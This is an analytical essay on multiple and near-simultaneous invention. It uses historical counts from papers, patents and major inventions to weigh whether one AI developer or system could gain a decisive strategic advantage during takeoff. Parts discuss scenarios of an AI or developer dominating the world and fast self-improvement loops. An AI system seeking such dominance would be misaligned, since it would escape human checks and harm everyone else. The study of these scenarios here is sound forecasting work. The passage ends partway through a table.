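# Near-Simultaneous Invention and the Chance of a Unipolar AI Takeoff

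## The question and the argument behind it

Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. The legal fight that followed cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879, according to the technology writer Brian Potter, reprinted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

Scholars call a discovery or invention a multiple when two or more people or teams make it independently. A multiple is near-simultaneous when they succeed within a short time of one another, which can mean hours, months or a few years depending on the writer. Potter regards such cases as common. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, for example, both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880.

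Several organisations are trying to build AI that matches and then exceeds human ability. If important inventions usually have several inventors, is there any reason to expect one of these developers to get far ahead of the others? The answer bears on who would control the technology and how cautious a developer will think it can be when a rival is close behind.

### Takeoff, dominance and lag

Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, one of Katja Grace's weekly reading notes on the book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. During a takeoff, the AI may reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it does most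 of the work of improving itself. Some other writers call a takeoff slow when economic growth speeds up without a sudden jump, even if the whole transition lasts only a few years.

An outcome is unipolar if one developer, state or AI system ends up with dominant power, and multipolar if several rivals keep enough power to check one another. Ability matters here only so far as it brings control. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that all the copies of one AI program might together far outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone dominance, because different parties might each control their own copies. She added that new technologies usually end up spread across society in this way.

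To turn a lead into a unipolar outcome, the leader would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other areas large enough to permit complete world domination. A company that earns most of its industry's profits does not have this advantage, and neither does a state with the best army, so long as others can still resist. A leader could also have it and not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not try to take control of the world, and readers who discussed Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have.

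The lag is the calendar time between the first developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. For the first developer, this time is its lead. The lag is easy to confuse with the capability gap, which is how much more the leader can do than the runner-up at a given moment. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead scores about 19 per cent higher than its rival. If the measure doubles every month, a developer three months ahead scores eight times as high.

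### The argument in five steps

In its simplest form, the case against a unipolar outcome has four premises and a conclusion. Each appears here with the kind of finding that would refute it.

1. Important and widely sought inventions usually have several makers. *A full count in which most of them had only one would defeat this.*
2. The gap between the first team and the second is usually short. *This is false if winners have typically had the field to themselves for many years.*
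3. Advanced AI belongs to this class of inventions. *It does not, if the decisive step is an idea that only one team is pursuing or takes resources that only one team has.*
4. A short gap leaves the leader too little time to dominate the others. *That fails if AI improves so fast that a few months are enough.*
5. So a unipolar outcome is unlikely. *The conclusion can still fail, even with all four premises true, if one party comes to dominate by some route other than finishing first, such as a merger or a government's seizure of its rivals.*

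The argument depends heavily on the words "widely sought". In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research on New Things Under the Sun, the economist Matt Clancy observes that the famous lists of multiples, such as the nearly 150 that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922, prove only that independent discovery can happen. They don't show how often it happens, because their compilers never surveyed all ideas. Studies that come closer to a full count in particular fields of science find a competing discovery for about 2 or 3 per cent of papers. On those figures alone, the argument's first premise would fail.

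But the average paper is a poor model for an invention that everyone wants. Clancy also reports evidence that teams crowd around problems they can tell in advance are valuable. In structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. He concludes that ideas whose importance is visible in advance have a good chance of being discovered by several people. Ideas whose importance shows only afterwards are fragile, because few people are working on them and a long time may pass before anyone tries again.

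Human-level AI is about as visible and widely sought as a goal can be, which favours the argument. But many teams might want the same result while only one pursues the idea that delivers it, and that idea might look minor beforehand. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, debated this possibility with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Grace understood him, Hanson thought they disagreed about whether any innovations in the basic design of AI systems remained that would have a very large effect. He doubted it, writing that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. In his experience, getting many details right mattered more. His evidence comes from one career, which had ended some twenty years before he wrote, and nobody in that period came near human-level AI. It makes a single decisive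 insight less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Another weakness is that the word "short" appears in premises 2 and 4 and may not mean the same thing in both. Bostrom's historical examples, as Grace summarizes them, show leading projects a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A historian of technology would call those gaps short, but for a developer whose AI takeoff lasts days, even a one-month lead is very long. The argument is valid only if both premises use the same standard, and that standard has to come from the takeoff. A gap is short if it is shorter than the time the leader would need to put itself beyond challenge.

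AI that does AI research is the most direct threat to premise 4. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the mechanism. Present systems help with parts of the work, such as writing code and generating training data. Future ones might do all of it, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new systems. Each AI would then develop a better one, and progress might become extremely fast. Sceptics often answer that hardware limits would hold this loop back. If they are wrong, a lag of a few months would become an enormous capability gap, so a forecast based on the record of invention could predict the lag correctly and still be wrong about the outcome.

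In a guest passage in Grace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different argument for the multipolar side. He argued that a small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size. He added that the group will usually sell or lease the technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

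The figure depends heavily on the budget. By the same calculation, a developer that spends a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold jump. A commenter on the post also objected that dominance might not require outproducing the world, since an advantage over the major armies could be enough. Christiano's more general point, that anyone who expects AI to give a small group control of the world has to explain what makes AI different from earlier technologies, does not depend on the figure.

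Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent. The remaining 59 per cent is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance of a unipolar outcome. A false premise removes the argument's support for its conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, a leader who is years ahead might still lack the means or the wish to dominate.

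### Frequency and gap

The first two premises are separate because how often an invention has a second maker doesn't determine how long that maker takes to arrive. Multiples can be common without races being close, since the second maker may arrive long after the first.

In New Things Under the Sun, Clancy supposes that an important discovery has a 10 per cent chance each year of being made by somebody else, for as long as nobody has published it. The chance that it goes unmade for 20 years is 0.9 raised to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. About 88 per cent of such discoveries would therefore be made by somebody else within two decades, but most of the races would not be close. The median wait would be between six and seven years, since 0.9 raised to the power of 6.6 is about one half. For the median to be six months, the yearly chance would have to be 75 per cent.

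The percentage also depends on the time window for counting rediscoveries. At Clancy's rate of 10 per cent a year, 10 per cent of discoveries are multiples if the window is one year, and 65 per cent are if it is ten. Both figures are correct, but unless the window is stated, readers can infer very little from the percentage about how close together the discoveries were.

Unlike real races, this calculation assumes that nobody hears of the original discovery. Once word gets out, rivals may copy the winner, which shortens the lag. They may instead drop the problem, as scientists often do when someone else has published the answer, and then no one else makes the discovery independently.

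Only the gap can be compared directly with how long a takeoff lasts, because both are lengths of time. A four-month gap is much longer than a two-day takeoff and much shorter than a twenty-year one. Bostrom used such comparisons to judge whether one project would go through takeoff alone or several would go through it together. The claim that 88 per cent of important inventions are multiples can't be compared with a takeoff in this way, but earlier in the argument it gives a reason to expect that there will be a runner-up at all.

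### Where the question came from

Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. Grace's summary of the chapter lists several factors that affect how far the leader is ahead of the rest: the speed of takeoff, how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or confiscate its gains, and how hard it is to catch a project that is already far ahead. She noted that few people believed one project would gain that control, often because they rejected Bostrom's view of takeoff. For example, they doubted that a single project could overtake the whole world in capability in less than a month.

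In her October 2014 post, she also proposed research that might settle parts of the question. She suggested measuring the gaps in development time between modern software projects and finding out what determines them. Engineers might spread ideas between projects by talking to one another or changing employers, or some teams might get too far ahead for others to follow. She also suggested studying how large a secret project can grow, using cases such as the Manhattan Project and the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park. Some of these ideas came from a list of studies on superintelligence strategy by Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on the risks of advanced AI.

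AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, discussed the same questions at a workshop on 26 January 2015, and its *List of multipolar research projects* gathers the participants' suggestions. One suggestion near the top is to treat AI as ordinary software and study how far ahead of its competitors the leading team tends to be, how often the lead changes, and how far a lead in one component produces a lead overall. The participants also wanted to know how likely a large company such as Google would be to lead a new field it chose to enter. Another suggestion is to record the "lumpiness" of progress in AI, meaning how unevenly it arrives, because large, irregular jumps would make it easier for a single project to gain a substantial advantage.

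AI Impacts marked both proposals as "concrete", its label for projects more likely to have answerable questions and workable methods. It is still hard to measure how far the second team was behind the first, because developers release software in stages and rival products seldom do exactly the same things. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as the same invention.

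## What counts as one invention made twice

Anyone who wants to count multiples first has to decide how similar the two inventions must be, how much one maker may know about the other's work, and whether describing an invention is enough or it has to work.

### From a list to a theory

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas concluded from their list of 148 cases that once an invention's preconditions are in place, someone will make it, although nobody can know beforehand what it will be.

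Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, called these cases "multiples" and allowed much longer gaps between the dates. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) included both discoveries made at almost the same moment and those in which a scientist unknowingly repeated what another had found years before.

Merton's own catalogue contains 264 cases between 1600 and 1950 according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025) in *Is Science Inevitable?*, and 261 according to Brian Potter in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Li and colleagues analysed how the cases were distributed, so their figure is probably the better one, but the difference is too small to affect any argument about multiples.

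Merton also made the much bolder claim, in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that appear to have had only one discoverer. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, single discoveries are "merely forestalled multiples". A laboratory that was only a year behind may drop the problem once another has published, and historians then find a single discovery.

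The evidence for this is mostly about how scientists behave. They keep early work secret, publish too soon and fight over who was first. In one survey of leading American scientists, rivalry ranked second only to curiosity as a motive for work. Merton noticed that even scientists known for not caring about priority usually did care. For example, Harvey Cushing described the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority, but the same book contains a letter in which Halsted insists that he anticipated another man's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

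Scientists who act like this clearly expect rivals to be close behind. They could be wrong, and the rivals they fear might have failed or taken another twenty years. Merton's claim is also very hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any discovery made only once would have been a multiple if publication hadn't cut short the other attempts. The work of the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish is a fairer test. Many of his discoveries were still unknown when he died, so they could not have discouraged anyone else from pursuing the same work, and other scientists later made them again. This is good evidence that others would eventually have made the discoveries, but not that they were close to doing so.

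### Three decisions

Almost any invention has several makers if it is described broadly enough. Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval invented a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons invented a different type in 1884. These count as one invention made twice, or a "multiple", if the invention is described as "the steam turbine", but as two separate inventions if it is described as a particular design. Potter includes them among his multiples.

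*Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of mathematical models that researchers keep rediscovering, uses a much stricter rule. It counts a later result as a rediscovery only if someone finds the same thing in the same way, so related models by Udny Yule and Herbert Simon are separate because their mathematics differs. Even so, almost everything in the survey was rediscovered at least twice. Yule published his process in 1925, Enrico Fermi rediscovered it in 1949, and two other researchers did so in 1999. Some multiples therefore meet a strict definition, although they can be decades apart.

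Li and colleagues define sameness by what a discovery does. In their scheme, two papers belong together if both displace the same earlier paper, in the way that light bulbs replaced candles. They measure displacement with an existing score called the disruption index:

*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that researchers have largely stopped citing the older work. On this test, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 made the same discovery, because both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. Their discoveries count as the same even though Church used a formal notation called lambda calculus and Turing used an imaginary machine.

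As a check, the three researchers took the most disruptive 2 per cent of papers and found that a paper shared a field with its most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent expected by chance. But the fields were as broad as molecular biology, so two papers can share a field, and even displace the same predecessor, without containing the same discovery.

Requiring independence can change a count just as much. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classed 64 of 80 Nobel Prize-winning papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread their findings over several publications. Only 34 papers had a counterpart by somebody else, which lowers the share from 80 per cent to about 43 per cent.

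For older inventions, we often can't find out what one maker knew of another. Potter left out work that looked purely derivative, such as Peter Durand's English patent on a way of preserving food that Nicolas Appert had developed. He did not exclude inventors just because they might have heard that others were trying. Werner von Siemens is harder to classify. He may have got the idea for an electric tram from Fyodor Pirotsky, but all anyone seems to know is that he had access to a publication describing Pirotsky's work. Potter generally accepted historians' judgment that two efforts were independent, so his count includes any mistakes they made.

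The remaining decision is how far the other maker has to have got. Potter's scheme is the clearest available. He went through about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970, looked for other people who had worked on each one, and sorted what he found into three grades:

- *Description.* Someone set out the idea, with a basic mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Remarking that a solid-state amplifier would be a fine thing to have is not enough.
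- *Serious attempt.* Someone tried to make the thing, again on a plausible principle, and may have failed. An alchemist trying to turn lead into ammonia would not qualify.
- *Success or near-success.* Someone made a version that worked or came close.

Potter accepts all three as multiples, but only when asking whether somebody else would have made the invention if the credited inventor had not. He doesn't think a person who described a device should share the credit for inventing it. About a third of his multiples are excluded if only successes and near-successes count.

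### Five cases

The jet engine is an easy case. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently built engines that ran. Potter dates the first runs to 1939 for Whittle and 1938 for von Ohain, while many histories put both in 1937. With either set of dates, the jet engine counts as a near-simultaneous invention if the window is about a year.

Several groups, among them the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's, tried to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure with a metal catalyst, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. Potter counts this as a multiple because Ostwald was on the right track, which is a reason to think that someone else would eventually have succeeded. But Haber and Bosch had no competitor with a working process.

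The telephone is a famous case but a hard one to grade. Potter was unsure whether Elisha Gray's work amounted to a serious attempt or only a description. The few hours between Gray and Alexander Graham Bell separate their patent office filings, which is different from the time between two working telephones.

Vulcanised rubber, which heat and sulphur make tough and elastic, is not a case of independent invention. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for making it, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. Hancock's work therefore doesn't show that the invention would have happened without Goodyear, though it does show how much a competitor can learn from the product alone.

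The transistor is the hardest of the five inventions to classify because it raises all three questions. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a semiconductor amplifier in October 1926. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had a different kind working at Bell Labs on 16 December 1947.

Sources disagree on whether Lilienfeld's amplifier ever worked. Laws (2013), in *Who Invented the Transistor?*, found no evidence that he built a working one, and Potter thinks the materials of the time almost certainly made it impossible. But Virgil Bottom, who had directed research at Motorola's semiconductor division, thought the patent records suggested that Lilienfeld had both designed and used such devices (*Invention of the solid‐state amplifier*, 1964). The Register's *The Transistor's Real Inventor?* (2007) adds that people have since built them and found that they work as he predicted.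 That supports his design but doesn't show that he could have made one in the 1920s, so "description" still seems the right grade.

It also isn't clear that Lilienfeld described the same invention. In his design an electric field controls the current through the semiconductor, whereas Bardeen and Brattain pressed two closely spaced gold contacts against a piece of germanium. Their colleague William Shockley had tried something like Lilienfeld's design in 1945, without success. According to Laws, no transistor of that kind succeeded until 1959.

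It is not certain that the two were even independent. Potter is fairly confident that the transistor was invented independently, since Lilienfeld's patent came to light only when Bell Labs went to file its own. But The Register mentions a claim that Shockley already knew about Lilienfeld.

Another transistor came much closer in time to the Bell Labs one. Early in 1948, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker built an amplifier at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris, also with two metal points touching a piece of germanium. Bell Labs did not announce its device until June. According to an account from the Computer History Museum, the two devices were almost identical. Alan Holden of Bell Labs went to see the French one in May 1949 and wrote to Shockley that the question of independence "would be hard to unravel".

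Two historians could therefore get every date right and still disagree about whether the first two makers of the transistor were 21 years or a few months apart.

### Are the descriptions too generic?

Critics have long suspected that many multiples exist only because historians describe inventions in generic terms. A historian who groups two different machines under "steam turbine", for example, counts two separate inventions as one invention made twice. The economists Jacob Schmookler and Don Patinkin and the historian of technology Edward Constant all raised versions of this objection. Patinkin suggested in 1983 that people should count as discoverers only if the discovery was the central message of their work, which would exclude anyone who merely mentioned the idea in passing.

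The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn had a similar doubt about the conservation of energy, a standard example of simultaneous discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes his description of the episode as the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces from which others would soon assemble the theory. On this view, each of the supposed discoverers had only some of the parts.

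The best reply is to look for multiples that nobody could describe more narrowly. Mathematics has plenty, because a theorem or a sequence of numbers leaves much less room for interpretation than "the steam turbine." The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions, appeared in two posthumous books, one by Takakazu Seki published in Japan in 1712 and one by Jacob Bernoulli published in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who studied possible contacts between the two countries concluded that the discoveries were independent, and remarked that nothing in the direction of mathematics at the time made these numbers inevitable.

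Whitty gives several more examples. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow both found what is now a basic theorem about which problems are hard for computers, though Levin's version was only roughly equivalent. Three separate proofs of one algebra result appeared around 2003, all using the same 70-page classification from 1987. Among physical inventions, the Paris transistor matches the American one down to the two metal points.

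Loose wording can't explain cases like these, but it may well explain many others. Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 inventions would probably be shorter if it were recounted strictly.

A generic description is the right one for some questions. A mine owner who needs a pump, for example, wants to know how many firms can supply one that works. If two can, it hardly matters to him that their engineers solved the problem differently.

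### How many people have to try

Merton himself cautioned that a discovery is inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

The chance that a problem gets solved depends heavily on how many teams work on it. Suppose each team has a 10 per cent chance of solving it within a decade, and that the teams succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 per cent with thirty teams, 65 per cent with ten and 10 per cent with one. Merton worried that funding agencies, by giving one grant per problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", might turn a nearly certain discovery into an unlikely one. This policy would also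 remove a safeguard, because scientists sometimes overlook a published result until somebody else finds it again.

Ability matters too, and Merton thought that genius was compatible with multiples. He thought that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to do it.

Some modern proofs need what Whitty calls "big machinery", long and difficult results that only a small group knows how to use, and the members of such a group tend to coordinate their work. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, used such machinery to prove a conjecture about colouring graphs that was then about twenty years old. More than one person had proposed the conjecture independently, but Whitty thinks there was very little chance of anyone else proving it in the same year.

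Advanced AI could have many potential inventors or only a few. Many capable people work on it, but if the decisive step requires equipment or skills that only two or three organisations have, only those organisations could take it.

### The first transformative AI

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Whether two developers who both build it have made one invention twice depends on why we are counting. Here we count to find out whether the leading developer would face a rival strong enough to check it, and that purpose settles most of the three decisions.

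First, we need a threshold for saying when each developer has made the invention. A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is a poor threshold, because it may take years to show and several developers' systems may contribute to it. A capability, such as being able to do all the work of an AI researcher, is easier to date. The choice of threshold can affect who counts as first and how far behind the next developer is. One developer might be the first to automate AI research while another is the first to build robots that can run a factory, and the lag could be weeks for one capability and years for the other.

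The design of the systems matters much less. Two developers who reach the same capability by different methods are still rivals, just as the mine owner's two suppliers are. Describing an invention generically weakens an argument that some particular invention was inevitable, but it is appropriate for this question.

Independence matters if the question is whether AI would have arrived without the leader. AI developers who read one another's papers and hire one another's staff could seldom pass a strict test of independence. The balance of power, though, doesn't depend on where the second developer got the method. Hancock's case isn't evidence that somebody else would have thought of vulcanisation, but once he had his own process, Goodyear was no longer the only person who could do it. However, Hancock needed a sample of Goodyear's rubber, and an AI developer that kept its best system to itself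 would give its rivals less to work from.

The second system has to work, because a rival that has only described a powerful AI system, or has tried to train one and failed, can't do much to restrain a developer that has one running. It does not have to be released, since a company can use it internally to speed up its own research. The lag should therefore be measured from the day the leader has a system good enough for serious use to the day the runner-up has one. Release dates could be badly misleading. If the leader tests its system for six months before release and its rival releases at once, the two might appear level when the leader is really six months ahead.

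None of the historical lists uses exactly these rules. Their compilers looked for independent inventors, so they left out copiers like Hancock, who would count here. Potter's full count also includes people who don't meet these rules, such as Lilienfeld and Ostwald. His narrower count of successes and near-successes is the closest match, although it probably understates how often others made the same invention at about the same time.

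## How often inventions have more than one inventor

The lists that Ogburn, Thomas and Merton compiled don't include a count of all discoveries, so they can't show how often discoveries had more than one maker. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would be about 15 per cent of the comparable discoveries in the period they covered if there were 1,000, but only about 0.15 per cent if there were 100,000. The compilers also searched for multiples, so a longer search would have lengthened their lists without adding any information about discoveries that had only one maker.

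To estimate how often inventions have more than one inventor, a researcher has to choose a set of projects, papers, patents or inventions without regard to how many makers each had, then look for second makers. A handful of researchers have tried this, and their estimates range from 0.02 to 55 per cent.

### Scientific papers

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the United States whether another scientist had ever published a discovery before they could. *Competition in Science* (1974) reports that more than 60 per cent said yes. According to Matt Clancy's review in New Things Under the Sun, 63 per cent of the 1,947 academics had been beaten to publication at least once, and 16 per cent more than once.

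Those percentages cover whole careers. For single projects, 1.2 per cent of respondents said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on at the time. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project and that the risk stays constant throughout, which roughly doubles the figure to about 2.5 per cent per project. This is compatible with the career figures, because a scientist who runs a 2.5 per cent risk on each of 39 projects has a 63 per cent chance of being beaten to at least one result.

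Hagstrom's respondents could only report rivals they had heard of, which lowers the figure, though some may have raised it by counting rivals whose results merely overlapped with theirs. The question also counted only scientists who had lost a race, so someone who published a month before a competitor would have answered no. This means that if 2.5 per cent of projects lose a race, about 5 per cent are in one.

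Structural biology has much better records. Most journals require researchers to upload each protein structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides each entry until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this delay to find races between teams. If a second team uploaded a structure of the same protein, or a very similar one, while the first team's entry was still hidden, the second team could not have copied the finished structure. The archive also keeps the losing team's entry even if that team never publishes.

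One of their races was to determine the structure of a complex of two proteins. A team in Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team, and the Irvine entry became public that June. The Leiden team learned of the Irvine structure while its own paper was under review, and wrote that the two structures were essentially identical.

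Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 structures, or just under 5 per cent. Counting each race once lowers the share to about 2.5 per cent. Clancy, who worked from a 2020 draft, reports that 2.9 per cent of proteins were discovered by more than one team.

Many entries in the archive are follow-up work on proteins whose structure was already known, and nobody can race to be first with those. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a companion paper on rushed research, counts only the first structure of each protein and finds that about 7.7 per cent were in a race. That is probably the best single figure for the share of discoveries in an ordinary field of science that involve a race.

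It still undercounts rival efforts. The two economists dropped races that ended less than two weeks apart and cases where a journal published both papers as companion pieces, so the closest finishes are missing. They also counted only losers that had finished. When they looked for teams that had collected X-ray data but had not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out, they found 1,778 losers beyond the 979 of the original kind with comparable dates. Including these unfinished projects nearly triples the number of losers, but it still misses teams that gave up before uploading a structure, because they left no entry.

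On average, the losing teams' papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners', or about 44 per cent of the pair's total. Losers who published within a month of the winner were cited just as often, while those about eight months behind were cited half as often. Any method that uses citations to find second discoverers will therefore find the close ones more easily than the late ones.

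Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to guess the chance that a competitor would publish first while their own paper was with a journal. The average guess was 27 per cent, but the chance estimated from the archive is about 3 per cent. Only 9 per cent of the scientists invited to take the survey answered, and those worried about competitors may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the gap weakens Merton's argument from scientists' behaviour, because scientists can worry a lot about rivals in a field where rivals rarely publish first.

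#### Words, pairs and vectors

Other researchers have searched the text and citations of papers for multiples. Painter and colleagues, whose 2020 study Clancy describes, looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to disease. They found 3,488 words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in at least one later year. Of these, 197 (5.6 per cent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

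Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 or 3 per cent is more realistic. Two papers can also borrow the same word from a neighbouring field without having the same idea. On the other hand, if one paper came out in December and the other in January, the pair doesn't count.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs. Dividing by PubMed's 29.3 million papers gives a rate of less than 0.04 per cent, but most of those papers could not have qualified, because each paper in a pair needs at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both must be available. The rate would be about 0.4 per cent if one paper in ten could have qualified, and about 3.7 per cent if one in a hundred could. Clancy doesn't know what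 share could have qualified, so Bikard's pairs are useful for studying twin discoveries but not for estimating how common they are. Hill and Stein add that the method cannot detect a pair if one paper received nearly all the citations or if one team abandoned its project.

The newest method has the same limitation. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn trained a neural network to give each paper two vectors (lists of numbers). The first depends on the earlier work the paper draws on, and the second on the later work that builds on it. Two papers that later researchers use in the same way end up with second vectors that are close together.

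The older disruption index can rank such pairs far too low. On 11 November 1974, for example, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and each cited the other. According to Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* (2026), the old index puts both papers in the bottom 1 per cent for disruptiveness, but the new measure puts both in the top 10 per cent.

Among 332,518 physics papers, the three researchers found 18,417 pairs from the same year whose vectors were closest neighbours. These pairs contain about 11 per cent of the papers, but they are only candidate multiples. The researchers checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and found that 34 had an independent rival. If the same proportion held for all the candidates, nearly 5 per cent of physics papers would be multiples. That is probably too high, since heavily cited papers are the most likely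 to have had competition.

### Patents

Bikard points out in INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery, but the system for rewarding inventions doesn't allow this. Second inventors are therefore harder to find, because a scientist who comes second can often still publish, while an inventor who comes second usually gets no patent and may leave no record.

American patent law used to produce a record of some near-simultaneous inventions. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications filed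 from 1996 to 2012, a slightly earlier period because decisions took a few years. That is about one decision for every 4,700 successful applications, or 0.02 per cent.

He deliberately counted every decision as a case of independent invention, although in 3.5 per cent of them the office ruled that the two claims did not conflict. This overcount is tiny compared with the number of cases he missed. An interference required two parties who had both applied for a patent and both thought they could prove the earlier date. The count therefore leaves out inventors who dropped a project after seeing a rival's patent, kept their invention secret, or decided that a legal fight would cost more than it was worth. So 0.02 per cent is the rate of formal disputes over who invented first, and the rate of independent invention could be many times higher.

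Rejections are a second kind of patent record, and they cover a longer period. Examiners reject an application if an earlier patent already describes the invention, and they note which patent it was. Cotropia and Schwartz looked at 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited just over 200,000 of them, about 14 per cent, when rejecting applications filed between 2008 and 2017.

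Most applications make several claims, and a rejection may concern only one of them, which the applicant can then narrow. Clancy therefore estimated the share of novelty rejections that ended the whole application. In a study by Frakes and Wasserman, examiners rejected 56 per cent of applications at some point for lack of novelty, and 32 per cent of applications never became patents. If all those failures had been due to lack of novelty, 32 out of 56, or 57 per cent, of the novelty rejections would have ended the application. Multiplying 14 per cent by 57 per cent gives 8 per cent.

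He treats this as an upper bound on the share of patents that somebody reinvents within a decade, and applications do fail for many other reasons. But the calculation leaves out people who would have reinvented something if a quick search had not turned up the patent, which makes the estimate too low. It also includes people who copied a patented idea and failed to disguise it, which makes the estimate too high.

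A change in patent rules gives some idea of how much of this reinvention was independent. In 2000, the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. According to Lück and colleagues, later applications that clashed with pending ones then fell by between 5 and 15 per cent. Publication presumably prevented clashes by inventors who would otherwise not have known about the earlier application. The other inventors could have found out and either didn't look or applied anyway, so it is hard to say how many of Clancy's 8 per cent were independent.

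### Major inventions

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* grades about 190 major inventions, whereas most papers and patents are minor. Potter took the inventions from a Wikipedia timeline of those whose effect on history was "profound, global, and enduring", and stopped at 1970 because historians may not yet have studied the later ones. He found that somebody else had at least described a workable version of the invention in 105 cases (55 per cent), and had succeeded or come close in 72 (38 per cent).

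Several of these inventions had many people working on them. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first ran his in the United States.

Even a random sample of only 190 inventions would give the 38 per cent a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. This sample isn't random because the inventions are famous, and fame affects the figure in more than one way.

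Historians have spent more than a century searching for the rivals of Edison and Bell, but nobody has done that for the average patent. This extra searching must explain some of the difference between Potter's rate and the patent rates. Potter doubts that anyone could do the same exercise for lesser inventions, since most rival attempts went unrecorded.

The timeline also includes only problems that somebody solved. A problem is more likely to be on the list if ten teams worked on it than if one team worked on an equally hard one, so the list over-represents problems that attracted many teams. This hardly matters for a forecast about the second developer of advanced AI, because that forecast also applies only if somebody has already succeeded.

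Fame can also lower the rate, because the timeline selects inventions that turned out to matter. Some of them, such as the safety lamp for miners, met an obvious need. Others, such as electrical induction, became important only later, so fewer people would have been looking for them. If half the list were of each kind, and only 10 per cent of the unsought inventions had a second successful maker, the sought-after ones would need a rate of about 66 per cent to bring the average to 38 per cent. Potter did not divide his list this way and thought it would be very difficult to do.

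### Why the rates differ

| What the researchers counted | Time window | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications in a dispute over who was first (New Things Under the Sun) | Overlapping claims | 0.02% |
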